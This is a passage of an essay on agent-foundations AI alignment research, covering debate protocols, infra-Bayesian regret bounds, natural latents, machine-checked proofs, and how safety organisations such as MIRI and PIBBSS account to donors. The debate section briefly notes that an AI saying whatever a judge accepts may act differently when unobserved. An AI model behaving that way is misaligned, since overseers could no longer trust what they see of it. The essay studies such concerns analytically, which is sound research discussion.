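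Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her. A single false paper would overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of picking it might be only one in 50. Under the new rules, Bob can point out that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small mistakes, and she loses.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, $\rho$, which is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. After Bob picks a part, Alice has to break that part down in turn, and the debate continues for $d$ levels until a person judges what is left. Provided that the sensitivity is at most $\rho$ at every level, they prove that if Alice's original claim is false,

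$$\Pr(\text{Alice loses})\ge \rho^{-d}$$

With 99 parts at each of three levels, checking everything would take 970,299 judgements. If $\rho$ is 4, a single debate needs one judgement and catches a false claim at least one time in 64. Repeating the debate about 190 times raises the chance of catching it to 95%.

Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better if people's answers to questions are all it learns about human judgement. If the sensitivity is 4 at each of the three levels, such a method needs at least 58 judgements to be right at least 95% of the time. Theorists can therefore stop looking for a much better protocol of this type. The guarantee is more useful than the ones for logical induction because a developer can calculate how many judgements it requires.

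The assumptions are demanding. The person must judge every simple question correctly. Everyone must agree in advance how the answers to the parts determine the answer to the whole, and an honest Alice must be able to find a suitable breakdown and get every part right. Many important claims have no suitable breakdown. If an argument has 99 steps and all of them must be correct, $\rho$ is 99. The claim that a large program contains no hidden back door seems to be of this type, since one bad line would make it false. Li and colleagues reply that people should be suspicious of any argument that depends on fuzzy human judgement at every step and fails if one step is wrong.

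The theorem also covers only how well honest strategies do in the game, not whether training will find them. Brown-Cohen's protocol guaranteed that Bob had a winning reply to each dishonest strategy, but he might need a different reply for each one. In the new protocol, one honest strategy works against all of them, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable. However, whenever the judge is right, an honest AI gets the same score as one that says whatever the judge will accept, and the two may behave very differently when nobody is judging.

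Experiments could show that debate is failing. According to Li and colleagues, earlier studies gave some evidence that debate helps certain limited language models judge other models' answers. The case for debate would be much weaker if debates between better-trained models did not help weak judges, or if researchers found few important questions with stable breakdowns. Defenders of debate could still blame poor training, because the theorem puts no limit on how much training the debaters need.

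### Guarantees for agents with incomplete models

Kosoy's draft *Optimal Predictors* was among the work that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016. In 2020, she and Alexander Appel gave the name infra-Bayesianism to her theory, which starts from one of MIRI's objections to AIXI, that a real agent is smaller than its world. In this theory, a model can leave most of the world unspecified and still be useful. Each model is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each action by its expected result under whichever distribution in the set is worst for that action.

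*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) describes a simple model of this kind. In each situation it recommends one action, for which it allows the set

$$\{\mu : E_\mu[f+r]\ge c\}$$

Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution over what happens next, $r$ is the immediate reward, and $f$ is a score for the situation that follows. The model therefore predicts only that the recommended action will bring at least $c$ on average, counting both the reward and the score, and predicts nothing about other actions. An agent can rely on such a model without knowing how the rest of the world works.

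Results in this area usually take the form of a limit on regret, the gap between what the agent earned and the best that any action could have guaranteed. Over $T$ rounds of a simple repeated choice, this is

$$\text{Regret}(T)=T\max_a\min_{\mu\in M(a)}E_\mu[r]-\sum_{t=1}^{T}E[r_t]$$

where $M(a)$ is the set of distributions that are possible if the agent takes action $a$. Suppose a courier can take a route that pays between $4 and $9 a day or a route that pays between $5 and $6, with no known pattern within those ranges. The best guarantee is $5 a day, so a courier who earns at least $500 in 100 days has no regret.

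At first the courier doesn't know the ranges and has to learn them by trying both routes. Suppose a theorem limits the regret to $10\sqrt{T}$ dollars over $T$ days. The average shortfall could be as much as $1 a day over 100 days, but only 10 cents a day over 10,000 days. A limit like this gives a rate of learning, which the logical induction theorems do not.

Specialists can follow how the programme has moved from one problem to the next. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), which MIRI helped fund, studies repeated choices like the courier's. The 2025 paper extends the theory to actions that affect the agent's later situation. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) addresses computing time, which matters because an agent could satisfy a regret bound and still need an impractical amount of time. Kosoy also published the agenda in 2018 and a status report in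 2023, so readers can compare her plans with what followed.

A proof that no efficient algorithm can learn the useful classes of models would be a clear setback. Such a proof might come within two years, but only a specialist could tell whether those classes were the ones that mattered. Outsiders can judge experiments more easily. For example, anybody with the code could test the claim in the title of *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). But an agent designed for the worst case ought to do better in the worst case. A sceptic would also want to know how much worse it does in ordinary conditions, because it avoids options with a bad worst case even when they usually give better results.

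Like logical induction, regret bounds bear only indirectly on safety, because they would help an agent with a harmful reward as much as any other. A steady flow of new bounds would show mathematical progress, but a donor could not infer from it that the alignment problem was closer to being solved.

### Translating concepts between minds

Wentworth and Lorell study whether an AI's internal concepts will correspond to ours. If they don't, telling an AI to protect people may not work, because nothing inside it matches what we mean by "people". Two minds can make identical predictions using completely different concepts, so accurate predictions don't guarantee that an AI shares ours.

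Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, found a condition under which translation is guaranteed. Take two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two separated regions of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. A "latent" is a variable that a mind uses to explain what it observes. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know $\Lambda$, further details of $X_1$ are no help in predicting $X_2$, and vice versa.
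- Redundancy: you can work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

Temperature meets both conditions. You can determine it from either region alone, and once you know it, you can't learn anything about the positions of the molecules in one region from those in the other.

Suppose a person thinks in terms of temperature, and an AI uses some other variable that fully explains the connection between the two regions. The AI's variable must then contain everything the regions have in common, including the temperature, so it is possible to work out the temperature from it.

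Wentworth and Lorell also proved that only natural latents have this guarantee. The AI might use the complete state of either region as its variable, since either one trivially explains the connection between them. A concept that is translatable in both cases must be recoverable from each region alone, which is the redundancy condition. The theorems hold approximately when the conditions do, which matters because exact natural latents are rare.

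The proof is simple, but its assumptions limit where the theorem applies. Both minds must divide the world into the same parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and make the same predictions about them. An AI that understands a subject much better than we do will not make the same predictions about it. Natural latents also don't always exist, and nobody has shown that concepts like consent or harm are natural. The theorem shows that a translation exists but gives no method for finding it inside a neural network.

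One attempt to extend the theory went wrong. Wentworth and Lorell also use a looser definition of a natural latent that allows irrelevant randomness, such as the temperature together with the result of an unrelated coin toss. They conjectured that whenever a loose, "stochastic" latent exists, a strict, "deterministic" one does too, with an error not much larger. In this example, you would drop the coin toss. They offered $500 for a proof, then spent most of four months on the problem and published their own proof in 2025. They wrote in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that they expected the result to be "foundational" for nearly all of their later work on the subject.

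Two researchers, Alfred and Jeremy, had planned to try for the bounty but decided to study the proof and improve its error bound instead. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes how they found a fatal flaw after about 20 hours and spent several more days making sure. Wentworth and Lorell withdrew the claim and published a new proof in August 2026.

The programme's claims were precise enough for outsiders to refute one, and its founders accepted the correction. Both facts are to its credit, but the correction came about because two people happened to have the time and interest. A programme with fewer readers might have relied on the mistaken claim for years.

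The mistake also had no bearing on whether AI systems use natural latents, which is the main question for alignment. Wentworth and Lorell point to signs that concepts converge: babies learn words from a handful of examples, and engineers can sometimes graft parts of one neural network onto another. But these observations are older than the theory, and other explanations might fit them equally well. A better test would be to predict which variables two separately trained networks will share, and then look for them. Wentworth and Lorell have suggested searching for stochastic latents in data by looking for three variables, each of which explains the connection between the other two.

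### Could an outsider tell within two years?

| Programme | What failure would look like | Could an outsider see it within two years? |
|---|---|---|
| ARC's estimates | No method beats sampling on trained networks | Yes, by running the code |
| Debate | Trained debaters don't help weak judges, or few important questions break down stably | Partly, though poor training could be to blame |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | No efficient algorithm for the useful models | Only with a specialist's help |
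| Natural latents | Separately trained networks rarely share the variables the theory picks out | Yes, if somebody runs the test |

ARC's programme is the easiest to check because its methods are compared with sampling, a standard ARC did not invent, and anybody can measure both the error and the compute used. If ARC still had no convincing example with a trained network by late 2028, a donor would have good reason to doubt the plan, unless ARC had again changed its target for good reasons, as it did when it stopped focusing on eliciting latent knowledge. ARC could prevent arguments about this by naming the networks and the date now.

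The natural latents programme could be almost as easy to check, but most of its work so far has been on theorems. The debate theorists state their assumptions unusually clearly, and experimenters can investigate several of them separately. Kosoy's agenda is the hardest for a donor to judge, though perhaps only because its practical stage comes later.

A target that is easy to check may still be the wrong target. A fast way to estimate how likely rare outputs are would be useful to engineers even if nobody defined the catastrophe that ARC wants to prevent. Meeting the target within two years would therefore be weaker evidence about alignment than missing it would be about the programme.

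### When proofs become cheap

Computers can now both check and write proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by a model that it had not made public. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. In August, OpenAI had estimated that finding solutions to ten open problems would cost about $2,000, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

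OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts in less than 24 hours, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable but worried about the unchecked ones.

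Writing the proof of the natural latents conjecture in Lean would have exposed the bad step before anybody built on it. But Lean only confirms that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, and people still have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. This can go wrong even with famous problems. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports on OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a long-standing question about the equations for fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thought the Lean code probably solved the problem, but by a different argument.

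Alignment theorists do not agree on what the corrigibility problem is, and machine-written proofs of Nayebi's or Thornley's theorems would not bring them to agree. Mathematicians, by contrast, had agreed on what the Navier-Stokes problem was.

When machines can prove theorems easily, a theorem's difficulty is a much worse measure of progress. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's reviewers estimated how long a graduate student would need to reproduce MIRI's results. If a machine can reproduce them in an afternoon, that estimate is little evidence for or against the work's value. Soares argued at the time that the important step was noticing which properties to ask for. According to an article quoted by Willison (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao expects a similar division of labour in mathematics, with people doing the creative parts and AI doing most of the technical work.

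So the evidence of progress lies in the choice of definitions, but proofs can still help test them. Logical induction was persuasive because Garrabrant and colleagues aimed for two properties and found that their definition also satisfied ten others from an existing list. If machines could produce proofs easily, researchers could list the properties they want from a correctable AI, give a machine the list and each rival definition, and see which properties follow and which fail. An outsider could understand the result without following the proofs.

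This works only if researchers write the list first and report every definition they try. If somebody tries 200 definitions, and each has a 5% chance of leading to an impressive theorem by luck, about ten will succeed, and a reader who sees only those ten will be far too impressed. Sutherland has a similar complaint about OpenAI, which he thinks should also publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve.

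A correct proof may also be too long for anyone to learn from. In late October OpenAI claimed to have a proof about Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and withheld the 1,147-page text while a committee of physicists examined it. Some uses in alignment would not require anyone to understand the proof. For example, a developer could rely on a debate protocol or one of ARC's estimators because its guarantee had been checked by machine, even if nobody had read it. But MIRI wanted deconfusion, which a proof that nobody understands cannot provide.

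## How do research organisations account to donors, and what do output counts show?

Much of this research depends on donors, who have to decide what to fund long before anyone knows whether the work will be useful. A specialist can check a proof or one of ARC's estimates, but most donors are not specialists, so they rely largely on what organisations tell them and on what other funders do.

### A charity evaluator's critique

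In 2012 Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, and he explained publicly why he would not recommend it.

One of Karnofsky's objections was to relying on theory at all. He put the chance that switching on the Institute's AI would lead to disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument that its goals were safe. He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where researchers prove that a scheme is secure and later discover that the proof, or the definition of security, was wrong. Karnofsky thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

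He preferred "tool" AI, which would work out the best option and display it, as Google Maps does with routes, rather than act on it as an "agent" would. He expected advanced AI to normally take the form of tools, and thought they could help people design safe agents later. The Institute encouraged people to think about building agents, so he concluded that its work would increase the danger if it had any effect, though he thought it far more likely to have none.

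Yudkowsky replied in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that getting the mathematics of a tool right isn't much easier than getting an agent's right, even if "tool" sounds safer in English. Another reader pointed out that people might follow a tool's plan without understanding what it would do. A systems administrator wrote that once a program reliably gives him the right answer, he lets it act without asking him. His comment has held up better than Karnofsky's expectation, since AI companies went on to build agents.

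The rest of the critique was about the organisation. Its output per person seemed low, and its staff appeared to spend most of their time on things other than theory. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Karnofsky also complained that it lacked "feedback loops", or ways to find out whether it was succeeding. It had committed only to basic goals, like a new website, or vague ones, like publishing more papers. He suggested that it seek endorsements from impressive people or invent something useful that outsiders would recognise, preferably something it could sell.

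Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's new executive director, accepted much of this. He said that when he phoned the Institute's advisers, most of them told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation, and that donations had kept it going until it found somebody who could. Muehlhauser explained the low output by saying that the Institute had concentrated on building a community because it did not yet have the money or the mathematicians for a research team.

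Karnofsky replied that a broader mission calls for a higher standard. A group working on one narrow problem can promise particular results, and donors can compare it with others working on the same problem. Almost any activity fits the mission of reducing AI risk in general, so donors have to be very confident in the group's people instead. By this reasoning, the 2014 agenda was an improvement because it gave donors a list of problems to ask about.

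### Small chances of large benefits

Supporters often told Karnofsky that the Institute deserved money even if its arguments were weak, because so much was at stake that a tiny chance of success was enough. He considered this a form of "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of getting it seems worth the money. The argument does not help donors choose between organisations, since any group that hopes to prevent a catastrophe can use it, however badly it is run. The Institute's leading figures also rejected it. Muehlhauser held that the chance of a large effect was not tiny.

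Large funders use a more moderate version. They accept that many grants will fail as long as a few succeed spectacularly, an approach Open Philanthropy calls "hits-based" giving. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that his views on the importance of metrics and feedback loops had changed "fairly dramatically", and he had come to give them less weight.

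Hits-based grants are hard to judge by their results, because funders make them expecting that each will probably fail. Suppose a funder thinks each of 20 independent projects has a 20% chance of a major success. All 20 would then fail only about 1% of the time, so if they did, the funder should conclude that it had been too optimistic. At a 5% chance each, they would all fail 36% of the time. A funder with many grants can therefore learn something from the results if it wrote down its probabilities first and can recognise a success, but a donor to a single organisation can learn much less. People also still disagree about whether logical induction was a major success, ten years after MIRI announced it.

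In *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024), Ryan Kidd explained why he had given $25,000 to PIBBSS, an organisation that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. He thought some of the basic research it supported was unlikely to prove useful, but might be critical if alignment turned out to be harder than he expected, or if there was more time before advanced AI arrived.

Kidd named the circumstances, so readers could question them. One doubted that good agent foundations research would change anything even if alignment was hard, because he expected companies to use much easier methods that rely on AI improving gradually. He thought those methods would probably be good enough if AI did improve gradually, but would fail if it improved suddenly, and by then it would be too late to switch.

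Kidd thought the research would be most useful in situations such as a long pause in AI progress, or a period when people have to supervise alignment research done by AI. The reader found the second the most persuasive argument for agent foundations. Donors can also start to check it, because researchers already use AI agents to do alignment research. If the people supervising those agents keep finding no use for the theory, Kidd's argument will weaken.

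### Work that nobody else will do

In its 2016 appeal to donors, MIRI argued that alignment could easily be many times harder than building AI, "in which case research efforts are currently being wildly misallocated". It added the condition that somebody had to find relevant problems to study. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), similarly treated neglect as only one of three criteria, along with importance and tractability. A neglected subject may or may not contain easy discoveries that others have missed.

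Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that universities and companies would neglect this work because companies favour research that brings profits and universities favour research that brings publications, while a non-profit can do useful work that brings neither. He thought it would make no sense for MIRI to recreate academia's pressure to publish, since it would then be better off at a university. He still said that MIRI planned to publish more in leading venues. But giving publication less weight also removes one of the few signs of quality that outsiders can see, and MIRI had little to replace it with.

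If neglect is the reason to donate, the case should weaken once universities and companies take up the problem. Both now work on AI safety in general, and the large AI companies have their own safety researchers. Few people outside a handful of non-profits work on agent foundations, so its supporters can still argue that it is neglected. But every year since MIRI published its agenda, it has become less plausible that other researchers stay away because they haven't heard of the problems.

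Karnofsky also argued that donors should not support an organisation just because nobody else works on its problem. He advised them to put the money into a fund for later grants and wait for something better. Muehlhauser objected that improving the Institute cost money, and that reforming it would probably be easier than starting a replacement. Donors who waited would eventually have had more choice, since ARC, Timaeus and Simplex all came later. But Christiano had collaborated with MIRI before he founded ARC, so donors who did not wait may have helped the newer groups.

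### Training researchers

An organisation whose research has not succeeded can still claim to have trained people who will do better research. In the discussion of Kidd's grant, Lucas, one of PIBBSS's leaders, described PIBBSS as largely "a talent intervention". Muehlhauser made a similar claim in 2012, crediting the Institute's essays on rationality, Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction and an annual conference with attracting able people. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three but did not think they were enough.

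Counting alumni does not show how many people a programme brought into the field, because some would have entered it anyway. PIBBSS reported that it became more selective as applications increased, keeping the number who passed the first stage the same for two years. The more selective a programme is, the more its alumni are likely to achieve, even if it teaches them nothing. A fairer test would compare alumni with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If both groups were doing equally good work five years later, the programme probably made little difference.

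PIBBSS's best example shows how hard it is to assign credit. In its 2024 request for funding, PIBBSS cited the paper by Shai and colleagues on belief states in transformers, which it had supported. Nora Ammann, a co-founder of PIBBSS, called this a great example of what it could do for a new idea, but noted that the idea was already relatively mature when PIBBSS began helping. A donor would want to know whether Shai and colleagues would have done the work without PIBBSS and, if so, how much later.

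Ammann, who had recently stepped down from running PIBBSS but was still on its board, had not been entirely happy with its research output in the first two years. She had seen many appealing theoretical ideas come to nothing because the researchers had no way to test them, and wrote that when theory is done on its own, it is hard to know "whether it's making progress at all". She proposed including more experimental work, at roughly 10–15% of a group of fellows. Above 20%, she would worry that PIBBSS was losing its character.

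Adam Scholl, another reader, doubted that quick experiments on current systems were so important. He found it hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon saying their work depended on such experiments. Lucas replied that he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon had not benefited from the industrial technology of their day. This seems right, since Carnot studied the efficiency of steam engines and Shannon worked for a telephone company. But neither had to guess what kind of machine his theory would apply to.

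### Changing how people see the problem

Many supporters think MIRI's greatest achievement was getting other people to take the risks of advanced AI seriously. Muehlhauser pointed out in 2012 that the leading AI textbook already had several pages on the subject and discussed work by people associated with the Institute.

Karnofsky went from recommending against the Institute to leading a funder that gave it millions. In Open Philanthropy's *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he listed the importance of AI risk as one of the three. He had guessed that AI experts had good reasons not to worry, and thought the difference between tools and agents might be one. He changed his mind after he got to know the field better, saw how people received Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from a 2015 safety conference in Puerto Rico.

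That explanation includes no theorems. It is evidence that arguments about AI risk, which MIRI had helped develop, influenced an important donor, but not that formal research did. An organisation that wants credit for influence should therefore say which of its activities produced it. A donor persuaded by MIRI's public influence might sensibly prefer to fund books and talks.

Influence can also be harmful. Karnofsky had worried that the Institute would persuade people to build the more dangerous kind of AI. If it had, it could have shown donors the same citations and invitations. The relevant evidence is what people did differently after they encountered the ideas. For theory, a useful example would be an engineer who made a safer design choice because of a result from agent foundations. Nobody had given Dewey such an example by 2017.

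### Comparing charities by their output

From 2016 to 2021, a writer who uses the name Larks published a yearly review for people deciding where to donate. Larks compared the research each AI safety organisation had produced that year with its budget, to get a sense of average cost-effectiveness, and compared its savings with its budget to see how urgently it needed money. In 2018 Larks believed that nobody else had attempted anything similar.

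The average cost per paper can mislead a donor, who needs to know what additional money would achieve. A group that produces ten good papers on $1 million spends $100,000 on each, but if one brilliant researcher wrote all ten, doubling the budget may add very little. A group with no papers so far may be about to finish something important. This measure also works poorly when an organisation keeps its research private, as MIRI did with much of its work from 2018.

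Larks eventually stopped writing the reviews, which had become a huge and somewhat painful amount of work. It was never clear how many people they helped. Readers upvoted them, but also upvoted posts that had taken much less effort. Like the organisations in the reviews, Larks had no good way of telling whether the work was useful.

In 2020 Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel published a bibliography of research on the safety of very advanced AI, partly to help donors compare organisations. A bibliography makes papers easier to count, but one result can span several papers. Soares, for example, treated three papers on reflective oracles as a single result, so by his own reckoning the ten agenda papers he counted between January 2015 and March 2016 contained fewer than ten results. Donors who use paper counts to reward results might therefore pay more for a result that is split across more papers.

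### What 800 links can show

The largest recent list is the 2025 edition of an annual "shallow" review of technical AI safety. It sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 research agendas. The numbers below cover some of its headings.

| Heading | Listed outputs |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking models to see how they fail) | 57 |
| Sparse coding (breaking a network's internal states into recognisable features) | 44 |
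| Agent foundations | 10 |
| Natural abstractions, the subject of Wentworth and Lorell's work | 10 |
| The learning-theoretic agenda | 6 |
| Debate | 6 |
| Heuristic explanations, ARC's approach | 5 |
| Tiling agents | 4 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | 4 |

The review lists more than four times as many outputs for sparse coding as for agent foundations, but this doesn't show that sparse coding is making four times as much progress, partly because the gap depends on how the review divides work into headings. MIRI's 2014 agenda also covered trust in successors and corrigibility, which the review lists separately. Adding "tiling agents" and the two headings under corrigibility brings the agent foundations total to 33, although some of these may be the same work listed twice.

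The count is also a poor measure of how much people work or achieve. The reviewers estimated that more than 500 people, mostly at AI companies, work on "iterative alignment", which means improving a model by repeatedly adjusting its output, but they list only 18 outputs for it, across two stages of training. Companies probably put much of this work into their products without publishing it.

A reader also can't simply compare the total with earlier years. In *Methodology*, which describes how the list was made, the reviewers explain the rise from about 300 links in 2024 to about 800 in 2025 by saying, "We looked harder and the field has grown." They estimate that the field grew by around 20% a year, which would have taken 300 links to only 360, so most of the increase came from looking harder. Even the total is uncertain, since they also report that about 700 of the links from their initial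 search made it in.

The reviewers try to include early work that is hard for outsiders to judge, but they admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", the kind that people can write a paper about. This particularly disadvantages theorists who spend years working out what the problem is. If Yudkowsky was right that stating problems clearly is most of the benefit, many of the important steps would never appear on such a list. But years of confusion that led nowhere would be missing too, so a missing entry isn't evidence of hidden progress.

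Mistakes are another difficulty. A reader from AE Studio, a company with its own entry in the review, noticed that three of the company's listed papers had correct links but nonexistent titles. The entry also cited a critique that seemed to be invented, with a placeholder instead of an address, and the reader suspected that a language model was responsible. The reviewers had used language models to process the links, and *Methodology* states that they watched the results closely and asked 50 researchers for quick comments. They spent only about two hours on each entry, so some errors were likely to remain. An ordinary donor would not know the correct titles, as this reader did.

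A list like this helps readers find out who works on a problem and whether they have published anything lately. The reviewers move inactive agendas to a "graveyard", so readers can see which programmes have stopped producing public work. They also list published criticisms, although they found few technical ones. They warn that leaving out a paper or researcher is not strong evidence against either. They don't collect funding figures, so a donor cannot use the review to calculate output per dollar.

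### MIRI's fundraiser in 2025

MIRI's 2025 appeal for donations led to an unusually direct exchange about accountability. A reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years, and suggested that if some projects were too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still report the hours spent on them and whether they were continuing.

A MIRI employee replied that the lack of a full list was due less to secrecy than to MIRI's wish to be free to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one in detail. He thought this approach suited donors willing to pay for experiments, and that donors who wanted a specific, known product should give MIRI less.

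The reader was not satisfied, because other organisations also change direction and run unusual projects but still have to explain to donors what worked, what failed and what it cost. He asked which of MIRI's projects had succeeded, how MIRI could tell, and why a donor should choose MIRI over those organisations.

Speaking for himself, the employee named the Agent Foundations team and MIRI's recent book as successes. He called the team "a slam dunk at the time" because it had produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. He said a large research effort in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, though he still thought it had been the right bet. He believed MIRI's estimates of its chances were fairly accurate, but could not offer comparisons that would help an outsider evaluate its next projects.

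He deserves credit for naming a failure. But he judged the failed project by whether it was a good bet and the successful ones by how they turned out. An organisation that can switch between these standards will rarely find that it made a mistake. His claim about accurate estimates would be the easiest to check. MIRI could publish the probability of success it assigns to each new project, with a date and a definition of success. After 20 or 30 projects, anyone could see whether those given a 30% chance had succeeded about 30% of the time.

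The "slam dunk" claim was also about influence, but the employee gave no examples of people outside MIRI's circle who had used the ideas. Some have, such as the philosophers who worked on the shutdown problem. The reader's question of whether this influence makes the team a better use of money than the alternatives went unanswered.

Soares had been more accommodating in 2016, when he told Lewis that donors who disliked risk were right to wait for clearer successes. He thought donors who accepted more risk would disagree mainly about how far to trust MIRI's mathematical intuitions. Lewis thought such intuitions had to lead to good papers or earn other researchers' respect before they could justify a budget of $2 million a year. Donors who waited have since seen *Embedded Agency* and a paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*, and could still reasonably disagree about whether those were enough.

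### Judges who know one another

The people who assess this research often also fund it, do it or train the researchers. Dario Amodei commented on a draft of Karnofsky's 2012 critique and was one of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers on MIRI in 2016. Kidd, who funded PIBBSS, runs MATS, another programme that trains alignment researchers. Coefficient Giving, which funds much of the field, also paid for the shallow review.

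Outside praise can come from people with ties to the organisation. In 2016 MIRI told donors that logical induction was being discussed on two mathematics blogs. Lewis objected that the bloggers were already close to MIRI. Soares replied that MIRI had never worked with one of them, Scott Aaronson, but confirmed that another person Lewis had in mind was a former intern who had sometimes tutored MIRI's staff.

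Funders also influence one another. Kidd made his grant through Manifund, which gives selected people a budget to distribute and publishes their reasons. Manifund reported in 2025 that early public comments by Kidd and Evan Hubinger had probably helped Timaeus raise more money from another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund presents this as a benefit, and it is one if the comments were right. But a donor who sees two grants may think the funders reached the same conclusion independently, when the second partly relied on the first.

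One funder's opinion may also have caused much of the drop in donations to MIRI's 2016 fundraiser. With four days left, the fundraiser had received about $384,000, compared with totals of $597,000 in 2014 and $955,000 in 2015. Soares estimated that this was only 35–60% of what those years suggested. He wondered whether donors expected Open Philanthropy to take over, or thought it wanted them to give less. Lewis suspected that Open Philanthropy's critical review had put them off.

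The best defence of this arrangement is that few people outside the circle know enough to judge. Kidd's position also gave him a reason to be critical, since PIBBSS and MATS do similar work. He warned that PIBBSS might be giving up its most unusual research to follow the mainstream, and he urged it to publish how it chose people and projects. One of its fellowship leads agreed that it didn't do this very well. Insiders' criticism of their own organisation, like Ammann's, deserves more weight than their praise, which is weak evidence.

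Published reasons help donors tell these apart, but the largest funder may now be giving fewer of them. In the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a speaker complains that nobody at Coefficient Giving still blogs the way Karnofsky used to. Coefficient Giving has published a request for proposals. *Methodology* lists it, alongside a funding programme called The Alignment Project, as another map of the field. Such documents show researchers what a funder wants to support, but a donor trying to learn from past grants also needs to know which ones disappointed the funder, and why.

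## Does MIRI's withdrawal from the research show that it failed?

MIRI has publicly given up on two parts of its own research, but neither decision is strong evidence that agent foundations failed. In 2020 its leaders announced that an effort they had started in 2017 had largely failed, but that was a different project. In 2024 they parted with the Agent Foundations team, mainly because AI was advancing quickly, which would count against almost any slow research, however good.

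### What MIRI gave up, and when

In early 2017, MIRI's senior staff concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, might arrive sooner than they had thought. One reason, according to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), was that AI research was becoming more exciting and better funded. By December, MIRI was exploring new research directions while continuing with agent foundations (MIRI, 2017).

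*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described these directions in general terms. Researchers were writing software to test their intuitions about alignment. The most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small corrections. Soares wanted a method that worked on as wide a range of problems as gradient descent but produced systems that people could understand and direct. He did not expect the new methods to match its speed, or to classify images any time soon.

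This work had a lot in common with agent foundations. Fallenstein had started a forerunner of the new work around 2015, and Soares warned that anyone who wasn't excited by logical inductors or functional decision theory probably wouldn't like it either. The main practical difference was that good engineers could contribute, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. Soares reported that nobody involved expected the research to end soon.

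Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was flawed. Some staff left and others tried to rescue the work. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) more mildly reported "less concrete progress than we expected".

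The 2020 announcement did not cover agent foundations, and a MIRI employee later confirmed that MIRI was still pursuing it. MIRI named two pieces of theory, Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, as its most interesting public work of the year. Cartesian frames treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as depending partly on how we choose to divide up a situation.

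The wider retreat was gradual, and MIRI (2024) dates the start of its cuts to alignment research to late 2020 and 2021. In 2023 it turned to persuading governments and the public to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and MIRI (2023) said that technical research was "no longer our top priority". In June 2024 MIRI announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against both.

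| Research | MIRI's verdict | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| The directions begun in 2017 | Largely failed (2020) | Progress too slow; cause of the failure unknown |
| Agent foundations | Unlikely to yield significant results in time (2024) | Rapid progress in AI |
| The whole alignment field | Far too slow to prevent disaster (2024) | Same deadline |

MIRI also praised the team's "stellar work", but organisations usually praise departing colleagues. The last row of the table is more informative. MIRI's leaders were already pessimistic about most other people's alignment proposals in 2020, and by 2024 they were pessimistic about the entire field. Anyone who takes their withdrawal as proof that agent foundations failed should, to be consistent, also accept their pessimism about experimental alignment research, which most critics of the theory would not do.

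### Research that outsiders could not see

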